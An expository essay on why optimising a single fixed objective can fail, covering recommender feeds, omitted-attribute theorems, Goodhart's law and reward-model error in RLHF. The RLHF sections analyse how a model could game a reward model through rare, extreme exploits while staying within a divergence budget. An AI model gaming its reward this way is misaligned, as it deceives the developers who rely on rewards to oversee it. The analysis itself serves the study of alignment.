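# The limits of controlling complex systems with a single objective fixed in advance

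## Controllers, objectives and complex systems

To control a system with a single fixed objective, someone chooses one quantity to represent success, then has a machine or an organisation maximise it. Engineers, economists and AI developers use versions of this method, as do regulators who set an agency one target. The method has produced chess programs that beat world champions, but it has also led to failures. Critics tend to describe these as one failure, although they have different causes and need different remedies.

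### A thermostat and a feed

A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, say 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and switches the heating on or off. The thermostat is a *controller*, which is anything that chooses actions to steer a system; a program, an AI model or a government agency can also be one. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, in this case to heat below 68 and otherwise do nothing. An *objective function* is a rule that gives every outcome a score for the controller to maximize. A suitable score for the thermostat would peak at 68 and fall with every degree above or below. The device is little more than a switch and contains no such score, but the score describes what the device is for. A *fixed objective* is an objective function that people choose before operation and do not change afterwards.

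The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) has the same parts as a thermostat, on a far larger scale. A model predicts how likely a reader is to engage with a post, such as by liking it or replying to it. According to X's description of the code, the post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. The ranking program is the controller, its policy is roughly to show the highest-scoring posts first, and the score is its objective function. Some control theorists explicitly treat recommendation as a control problem. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) models readers' opinions, each a number between 0 and 1, as the state of the system, which for a thermostat would be the room temperature. The controller's action is the position, on the same scale, of the item it recommends. Readers engage more with items closer to their existing opinions,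 and the objective is their total engagement over an unlimited future.

The *true objective* is what the people responsible for the controller want, whether or not they can write it down. A *proxy* is the objective function they give the controller instead. The thermostat's owner wants comfort, and a reading near 68 is a decent proxy for it. The gap is wider with feeds. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020) points out that recommenders often optimise views or clicks when the business wants revenue or returning users. Readers want something else. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them.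 The proxy fails if X wants to serve its readers' values, but it may be adequate if the company only wants their attention. Anyone criticising a proxy therefore has to specify whose true objective it fails to match.

### What makes a system complex

The temperature of a house is easy to control. The thermostat regulates only one *attribute*, meaning one aspect of the world that people care about. The room warms up soon after the heating comes on, the physics of heating is the same every winter, and the house does not adapt its behaviour to get more heat. For the purposes of control, a system is complex to the extent that it lacks these properties.

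The attributes of a complex system are coupled, so changing one also changes others. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a thumbs-up. According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), the company's internal evidence linked the heavy weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content.

Effects can also arrive late or outlast their cause. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined index of views on policy and current events, though their party allegiance did not change. Users who switched away from it showed no comparable shift. One likely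 reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. The evidence for a lasting effect is indirect because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that turning off a controller may not restore the system's earlier state.

Conditions also change, so weights that work well in a quiet month may work badly during an election. What people want from the system can change as well. *Drift* is gradual change of either kind after the objective is set.

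Finally, some of a complex system's parts are people, who react to the controller. Facebook's ranking algorithm is one such controller. After the company changed the algorithm's weights in 2018, European political parties felt that it had forced them to make their posts more negative, according to leaked company documents that Milli and colleagues quote.

### Adding scores together

X's score is a *weighted sum*: several scores, each multiplied by a fixed weight, added into one. TikTok's formula, which leaked, had the same form:

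score = P(like) × w₁ + P(comment) × w₂ + E(playtime) × w₃ + P(play) × w₄

Here P is a predicted probability, E an expected amount, and each w a weight. Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula itself, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X released a newer set of working weights on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a like counts 0.5 in that set, and Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much. Because the weights multiply predictions, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a copied link adds 0.2.

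Milli and colleagues write that platform employees usually choose the weights, based on trials with users, surveys and their own judgement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a feed in which users instead set weights on the values they want posts to express. This changes who chooses the weights, but the program still ranks posts by a single total.

An invented example shows the effect of the weights. A platform scores three candidate ranking rules out of ten on two objectives: how much readers engage, and how worthwhile they judge the feed a week later.

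| Ranking rule | Engagement | Later judgement | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Rule C can be eliminated because B beats it on both objectives. A and B are both *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other rule on the list improves on either of them in one objective without doing worse in the other. The weighted sum selects B when the weights are equal and A once the weight on engagement passes 4/7 (about 0.57). The scores don't determine what the weight should be. Whoever sets it is judging how much a reader's later regret matters, even if the choice feels technical.

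### Wiener's warning and Russell's standard model

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in animals and machines, gave the classic statement of the worry about objectives in a December 1959 lecture. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper draws on stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His military example is a machine that learns from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine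 may win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A wrong purpose is a nuisance in a slow machine that someone is watching. Wiener worried about a wrong purpose in a machine that acts faster than its supervisors can respond. An off switch is not enough in that case, because supervisors also need to learn in time that they should use it. Wiener compared the human supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signal reports the position of the limbs.

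Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, extended the warning into a criticism of AI as a field. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the prevailing approach to AI the "standard model", in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Control theorists who minimise a cost function, statisticians who minimise a loss function and economists who maximise welfare work in the same way. Russell credits the approach with great success but considers it a mistake, because machines, unlike people, pursue objectives that someone else has given them, and outside a laboratory or a game board people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly. The more capable the machine, the more harm these omissions do.

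Few AI researchers defend the standard model as a doctrine. It is more a habit, which persists because most algorithms need some specification of the goal before they can run. Russell accepts the model as a special case, sound wherever people can completely specify the relevant objectives within the machine's scope of action. The disagreement is over how many real tasks meet that condition, and how much harm results when the specification is slightly incomplete.

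Russell also explains why doubt about the objective changes nothing by itself. A controller that is unsure which of several objectives is the true one can maximise their probability-weighted average, which is just another fixed objective. The doubt matters when the machine can receive further evidence about what people want while it runs. This is the idea behind the "assistance games" that Russell proposes as a replacement.

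### Single, fixed and maximised without limit

Critics of the standard model tend to group together three of its features: the controller has a single objective, the objective is fixed at the outset, and the controller maximises it without limit. A designer can drop any one of these and keep the other two.

In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner could give the program separate scores for output and unsold stock, then choose among the Pareto-optimal plans it finds. The owner could also score output alone and replace that objective when the warehouse fills up. A third option is to keep output as the only score permanently but cap it, with full marks at 10,000 bottles a week and no credit for more. Any of these might have prevented the bankruptcy, but under different conditions. Separate scores help only if somebody thought to list unsold stock. Replacing the objective helps only if the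 owner learns in time that the warehouse is filling up, which doesn't happen in Wiener's story. A ceiling works without that information, provided it is set at the right number in advance.

A thermostat has a single fixed objective, but it does not maximise without limit, because once the room reaches the set temperature of 68 degrees, more heating would not serve that objective. It is therefore poor evidence that single fixed objectives are safe in general, and arguments about machines that maximise without limit do not apply to it.

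### Feedback and revision

*Feedback* here means choosing new actions in response to results while the objective stays the same. *Revision* means changing the objective itself during operation. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris used a thermostat to draw much the same distinction in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1977). He calls it single-loop learning when the thermostat turns the heat on or off to hold 68 degrees, because nobody questions the underlying program. According to the explainer *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, double-loop learning "involves changing the setting on the thermostat".

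Arguments about control go wrong when they confuse adaptation with a change of objective. A controller with a fixed objective can still adapt. A thermostat handles a cold snap without anyone touching the dial, though its feedback cannot show that the occupants have gone on holiday and no longer want the house at 68. A system can also keep learning without changing its original objective. A feed that retrains every night on the day's clicks changes its predictions and its policy, but it may be optimizing the same score as it did a year ago.

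Whether a change counts as feedback or revision depends on which controller is meant. Wiener described game-playing machines that stopped from time to time to work out which weighting of factors, such as pieces gained or mobility, best matched the games they had won. The machines changed their weights but always chose them by the same standard, winning, so this is feedback. On X, the weights are the ranking program's objective function, and changing them is revision. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's personal log of the public code, lists the weight on a predicted "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in December. But if employees make such changes only to keep more users coming back, the company as a whole may be a controller with that fixed objective, and changing the weights is one of the actions it takes to pursue it.

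### Why people choose a single fixed objective

A single score is clear, testable and easy to optimise. Staff can read a list of weights, argue about it and change one entry, which Milli and colleagues give as a reason why simple weighted sums remain widespread although more elaborate automated methods exist. Two policies can be compared by their scores without further debate, and most algorithms developed in AI and engineering are designed to raise or lower one number. Some researchers go further and hold that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence in general.

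A single fixed objective has worked best where success is easy to define. Russell's examples include Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go player in 2017. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, add code that must pass tests and mathematics that a checker can verify. They also state that a single score is valid only if the things that matter are measurable, comparable on one scale, stable across contexts, and legitimate to trade against each other. Winning at Go meets all four conditions.

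A clear scoring formula does not make its results equally clear, though. When Twitter's formula came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that doubling a post's score does not double its audience, because reach also depends on how the algorithm and its users influence each other, which the formula does not describe.

Developers often train an AI model on a fixed objective by using a *reward*, the score that a learning system receives at each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward, but the resulting policy need not contain the objective, just as the thermostat contains no score for 68 degrees. Wiener's checkers machines, for example, could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of working and play. But they were clumsy at finishing a game, because they used the same strategy at every stage and it suited a crowded board better than an empty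 one. Their training had favoured whatever won games, yet in the endgame they followed a habit that had worked earlier. Training a model on a fixed objective therefore doesn't establish that the model has a fixed goal, or that any such goal matches the objective. That has to be judged from the model's behaviour, above all in situations unlike those in its training.

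## What happens to things the objective leaves out

Unsold stock piled up in Wiener's bottle factory because the program's score didn't count it. Any objective for a complex system is likely to have gaps like this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, because both have trouble putting everything they intend into terms that another person or a machine can carry out. Designers overlook some attributes, and they leave out others because they cannot measure them or because including them would cost too much.

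Stuart Russell warns that when an objective depends on only k of a system's n variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in Soares, 2017, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*). The optimiser might also leave an omitted variable alone, or even improve it by accident. Russell does not specify when the extreme values occur or when they do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer both questions for a simplified world in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

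### The model and its first theorem

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. *Utility* is the person's score for a state of the world, so it represents the true objective. The person has to work through a machine, whose proxy includes only J of the L attributes. They call the others *unmentioned*.

Raising any of the L attributes uses more of a shared, limited resource, such as money or screen space. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as that limit allows.

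By Theorem 1, if the state of the world settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its floor. Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which one of these attributes, say diversity, is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy, say revenue. The new state would be within the resource limit and have a higher proxy score, because diversity doesn't count towards that score. The machine therefore could not have settled on the original state. The same argument works for any omitted attribute, and for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes.

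The outcome the theorem describes need not harm the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the result is "not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". Suppose that utility is A + C, the proxy is A alone, and the resource limit is A + C ≤ 2. Starting at the limit, the machine lowers C to its floor and raises A by the same amount, so utility stays at 2 and the person is no worse off.

### When the losses have no limit

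For any level of utility, however low, Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which a machine that optimises its proxy as far as possible will end up below that level. This holds for any optimisation algorithm and any proxy that leaves out at least one attribute.

The compactness condition requires the states that are both possible and acceptable to form a *compact* set. Here, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit without the state becoming impossible or unacceptable. The example with A + C does not meet this condition, because A can keep rising as C falls while utility stays at 2.

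The other condition is that at least one attribute the objective leaves out can fall low enough. If diversity can fall only slightly below its present value, the machine will reach that limit before it does much damage.

The proof uses the same exchange. Compactness guarantees that some acceptable state has the highest proxy score of all acceptable states. From that state, the machine can still lower an unmentioned attribute, if it is not already at its floor, and spend the freed resource on the proxy. The resulting score is higher than that of any acceptable state, so a machine that continues to the maximum must end up outside the acceptable states. Without compactness, a highest-scoring acceptable state may not exist. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that someone could then construct a proxy that the machine maximises while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

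The two-attribute example becomes dangerous if the resource limit is changed to e^A + e^C ≤ 2. Utility starts at 0, with A = 0 and C = 0. Lowering C always allows slightly more A, so a machine that maximises A pushes C down to its floor, even though A can never exceed about 0.69. Utility ends near −9.3 if the floor is −10, and near −99.3 if it is −100.

Every attribute has a floor, so the loss in any particular world is finite. The "arbitrarily low" utility in the paper's abstract means that, for any level of utility, there are possible floors that would let utility fall below it. Under some technical assumptions, compactness follows from diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less utility, tending towards none. Many things that people want have diminishing returns. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy or restricts side effects,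 and the same paper shows that doing either can, under further assumptions, prevent the loss.

### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited page space. The designer includes only A and B in the proxy. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and community well-being is extremely hard.

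In this example, the system begins with a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. It starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget of 100 and has a utility of 16. The controller then raises A and B together while C and D fall together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
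| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises to 20 and then falls because each extra point of proxy score takes away more diversity and well-being than the last. At the start, diversity falls by about a seventh of a point per extra point of revenue. The rate is one for one at (5, 5, 5, 5) and about seven points of diversity per point of revenue at (7, 7, 1, 1). The controller keeps making the trade however large the loss. The last 0.14 points of proxy score, about 1% of its total rise, remove two points of diversity and well-being combined and lower utility from 16, its starting level, to 14.1.

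That is a loss of 12% from the start, which is not catastrophic. The loss is bounded because this version of the example puts the floor at zero. With a sum of squares, a well-being of −3 uses as much of the budget as a well-being of 3, so the controller gains nothing by going below zero. The loss would be unlimited only if damaging the community kept freeing resources however low its well-being fell. The example therefore illustrates Theorem 1 well but not the unlimited losses of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting that theorem's conditions.

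With the floor at zero, the result also depends on how many attributes the designers leave out. A proxy that includes only revenue ends at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that includes everything except well-being ends with the other three attributes at about 5.8 each. Its utility is 17.3, which is better than the starting point even though well-being has fallen to zero. So an incomplete objective can still be better than no optimisation if the omitted attribute cannot fall very far.

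### Why early success misleads

In the table, overall utility increases during the first two thirds of the proxy's rise. An overseer who measured all four attributes at that stage would be right to call the result an improvement, but wrong to infer that raising the proxy further would keep helping. The proxy alone can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after utility peaks. A real overseer probably wouldn't have the utility column, since attributes are left out of objectives partly because they are hard to measure.

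A rise in average satisfaction can also hide the damage. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18.

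Short trials add to the problem because they can miss or misjudge long-term effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. A two-week trial would miss most of it. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, which a careless analyst could take for engagement. Later, they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Early results can also make a change look worse than it is. In one test at Meta, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group a year later.

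The Bing result also points to a gap in the model, in which attributes can only compete for resources and can't support one another. An objective that leaves out search quality would still protect it indirectly if it counted return visits over a long enough period, because users who lose confidence stop returning.

### Testing the assumptions

Ranking feeds fit the assumption of scarce shared resources fairly well. A screen has one top position, so a post that moves up displaces another. But scarcity only forces a trade-off once the resource is fully in use, and a system with slack can improve on every attribute at once. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* may describe such a case. In this 2026 field study at Netflix, better recommendations raised engagement and also moved viewing away from the biggest hits, because the system replaced poorly matched hits with less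 famous titles that suited the viewer better. Variety increased even though a score based on engagement doesn't reward it. Theorem 1 would apply only after the system had exhausted these easy gains.

The model also assumes that the score always rises with more of what the proxy measures. This is true of clicks, revenue and bottles, but the thermostat's score has a peak. Even with a ceiling on the score, a controller that maximises the *probability* of success can have reason to keep going. Soares uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, whose task is to fill a cauldron. If a full cauldron earns full marks, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, can still raise its expected score by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

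Real systems most often violate the assumption that the controller optimises all the way. In the recommender example, the result depends on whether someone stops near a proxy score of 10 or lets the system run to 14.1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It studies fixed objectives that score outcomes, and shows that a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than one acting at random unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The agent must be capable because great damage takes competence, whereas a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes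 together, but human preferences probably have more structure than that, so I would not read the theorem as a forecast.

Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can give, there is some proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised by a limited amount, though the theorem does not specify that amount. Developers already limit optimisation in this way when they stop training early or penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour.

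Social feeds and businesses run to maximise a single output figure therefore at least roughly meet the assumptions about scarcity and unlimited reward. They only partly meet the assumption about complete optimisation, because staff intervene and customers leave.

### Evidence from social feeds

The "For You" feed on X is a well-documented case. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give the detailed results of the survey that Stanford HAI described. They classified posts by 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and checked how each user's own priorities correlated with the values in posts from accounts the user followed. The average correlation was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But when the algorithm chose among those same posts, it tended to amplify values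 that mattered less to the users, with a correlation of −0.150.

Replies may explain part of this. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, and it raised a post's score even if the person was likely to reply because they disliked the post. The posts that Democrats liked tended to match their values (0.254), while the posts they replied to ran slightly against them (−0.070). For Republicans, replies were weakly in line with their values, and the feed was also much less misaligned (−0.041, against −0.229 for Democrats). A replication found a slightly positive figure for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and few participants supplied usable data on replies and likes. Their results match the direction that the model predicts but not its end point, since a correlation of −0.150 is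 far from the minimum possible value of −1.

An experiment on the social network Bluesky gives firmer causal evidence. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared.

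The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to the most prolific posters. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. If these results hold elsewhere, people can enjoy a feed without much of the outrage, but an objective that omits civility does not reward the controller for removing it. The researchers caution that Bluesky's users lean left and that two months is a short time. A company might also face a trade-off that the participants did not, because a feed that people enjoy more does not necessarily bring in more revenue.

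Trying to protect something the objective leaves out, without changing the objective, can backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. This likely happened because the campaign revealed that users wanted more celebrity videos than the recommender had been showing them. The recommender learned from the response and kept showing related videos after the reminders stopped.

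## What happens when the objective measures badly

An objective that covers everything that matters can still fail if it measures some of those things badly. Suppose a platform wants worthwhile posts and asks readers to rate them. Each rating depends partly on the post's quality and partly on the reader's mood or a mistaken tap. A controller that picks the posts with the highest ratings will favour good posts, but also those rated too highly by chance. The damage depends on how large the errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

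### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank chose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Many people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

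Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes an interview for the book *Tickbox* in which he said he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Goodhart's law describes a pattern but doesn't predict when a measure will fail or how badly. His own explanation is mostly about people changing their behaviour to meet the target, but a noisy measure can mislead a controller even when nobody reacts to it.

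### Selecting on a noisy score

Write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is an option's true value and X is the measurement error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Among options with a score of u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1/2, so half of any gain in score is real. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), and only a tenth of the gain is real.

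The table gives the average result when a controller takes the highest-scoring of several options, with σ_V set to 1.

| Number of options | True value if there is no error | Score, equal error | True value, equal error | Score, triple error | True value, triple error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 15.38 | 1.54 |

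The highest scores overstate true value, and noisier measurements produce higher scores and worse choices. Still, true value rises down every column, so with errors of this kind, searching harder helps and the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. The overseer only needs to discount its score. This may explain some of the central banks' trouble, since each bank picked the measure with the best record, and the best of several records is probably partly due to luck.

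### Errors with heavy tails

Errors that follow a normal distribution are almost never enormous. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are uncommon but do occur. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of optimisation entirely.

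Suppose V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, as before, but the error exceeds any large x with probability 1/x³. An option could score 20 with a true value of 10 and an error of 10, but the chance of a true value that high is about one in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 20 is one in 8,000. So nearly every option that scores 20 or more does so because of error, and the average true value of such options is only about 0.15. Among options that score at least 200, it is about 0.015. If the errors were normal with the same spread as V, options scoring 20 or more would be extremely rare, but their average true value would be about 10.

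Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a little misleading because the result in this model is no worse than choosing at random. The problem is that a great deal of optimisation keeps raising the score but produces no gain in average true value.

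### Why a penalty for straying may not help

AI developers often try to limit the effect of errors by keeping a model close to its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer. They then train a language model to maximise

E[U] − β × KL

where U is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from those of the original. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give it than the original was, then average over the trained model's responses. The reward model is probably most accurate on familiar kinds of response, so staying near the original should keep its errors small.

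This works poorly against heavy-tailed error, because the penalty is small for making a very rare response somewhat less rare. In the example above, the original model gives responses with an error above 1,000 one time in a billion. If training raises that to 1%, the average score goes up by at least 10, and the divergence is only about 0.15. If the model instead gives responses with an error above a million one time in 100,000, the average score still goes up by at least 10, and the divergence is about 0.0003. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes.

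Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from that model. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves it near its starting level. They do not prove that training will find these policies. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together under an ordinary divergence penalty, which would leave room for true value to rise.

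The paper's greater concern is with developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it games the reward, and how extreme the gaming is. More extreme gaming uses up more of the allowed divergence, so the model has to use less elsewhere. Once the reward is large, the model loses less by lowering the quality of its normal responses than by gaming less often.

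Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. If developers cap the reward of a stock-trading program, for example, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, so the program has no extra incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

### When optimisation pays

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value V and error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets V rise without limit. An inaccurate reward model can therefore still be worth optimising hard.

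Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for options with a true value below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre options in between it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none is heavy-tailed. Yet as the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it approaches zero, because a mediocre option is more likely than an excellent one to get a very high score.

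Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models of the time, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Each model scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed overall, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would overrate. A model that produced the best example from this search in 1% of its outputs would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare and extreme errors.

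These are small models by the standards of 2026, so the result doesn't show what later reward models are like. It also makes an earlier finding puzzling. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually made responses worse, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, and that whatever made the reward model overrate a response also tended to make the response bad.

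### The angle between proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of systematic mismatches like this, without any random error. It uses small simulated worlds with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is represented as an arrow, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. Two rewards whose arrows point the same way within this space rank all policies identically, and a wider angle between the arrows means more disagreement about the ranking.

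A walker in a fenced field earns a point for every metre of progress north, but the field's owner wants progress north-east, 45° away. In the open field, each metre walked north gives the owner about 0.71 metres of progress. Then the walker meets a fence that runs 30° north of west. The walker follows it because each metre walked still gains half a metre north, but each metre also loses the owner about 0.26 metres of progress. The walker's points, which are the proxy, keep rising, while the owner's progress, which is the true reward, rises and then falls. If the fence ran 60° north of west instead, following it would increase both.

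If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is under 90°, training improves both at first, until it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to turn. True reward may start to fall at any of these turns. Sharper turns are riskier and come later in training, when the proxy is improving more slowly per unit of distance.

This leads to a stopping rule. The designer first chooses θ, the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than sin θ times the gain from moving freely in the proxy's direction. If θ is 45°, the cut-off is 0.71 of that free gain. The walker would gain only 0.5 along the first fence, so should stop on reaching it. If the gain per unit of distance only shrinks during training, this stopping point has the best worst case over all true rewards within θ of the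 proxy.

The guarantee can make the walker stop too early. If the fence runs 30° north of *east*, the walker again gains 0.5 per metre and stops, although each further metre would have been worth 0.97 to the owner, who wants to go north-east. The rule is based only on the owner's preferred direction being within 45° of north, so it has to allow for an owner who wants to go north-west.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, which gave 30,400 data points. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Because the rewards were randomly generated, the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often real training runs go wrong. The lost reward is the more useful finding,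 and it makes the rule a poor choice unless optimizing too far is much worse than stopping too soon.

The designer also has to know the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. If the estimate is too large, training only stops sooner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a more expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgement, which is sensible where such a measure exists.

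### Quantilisation

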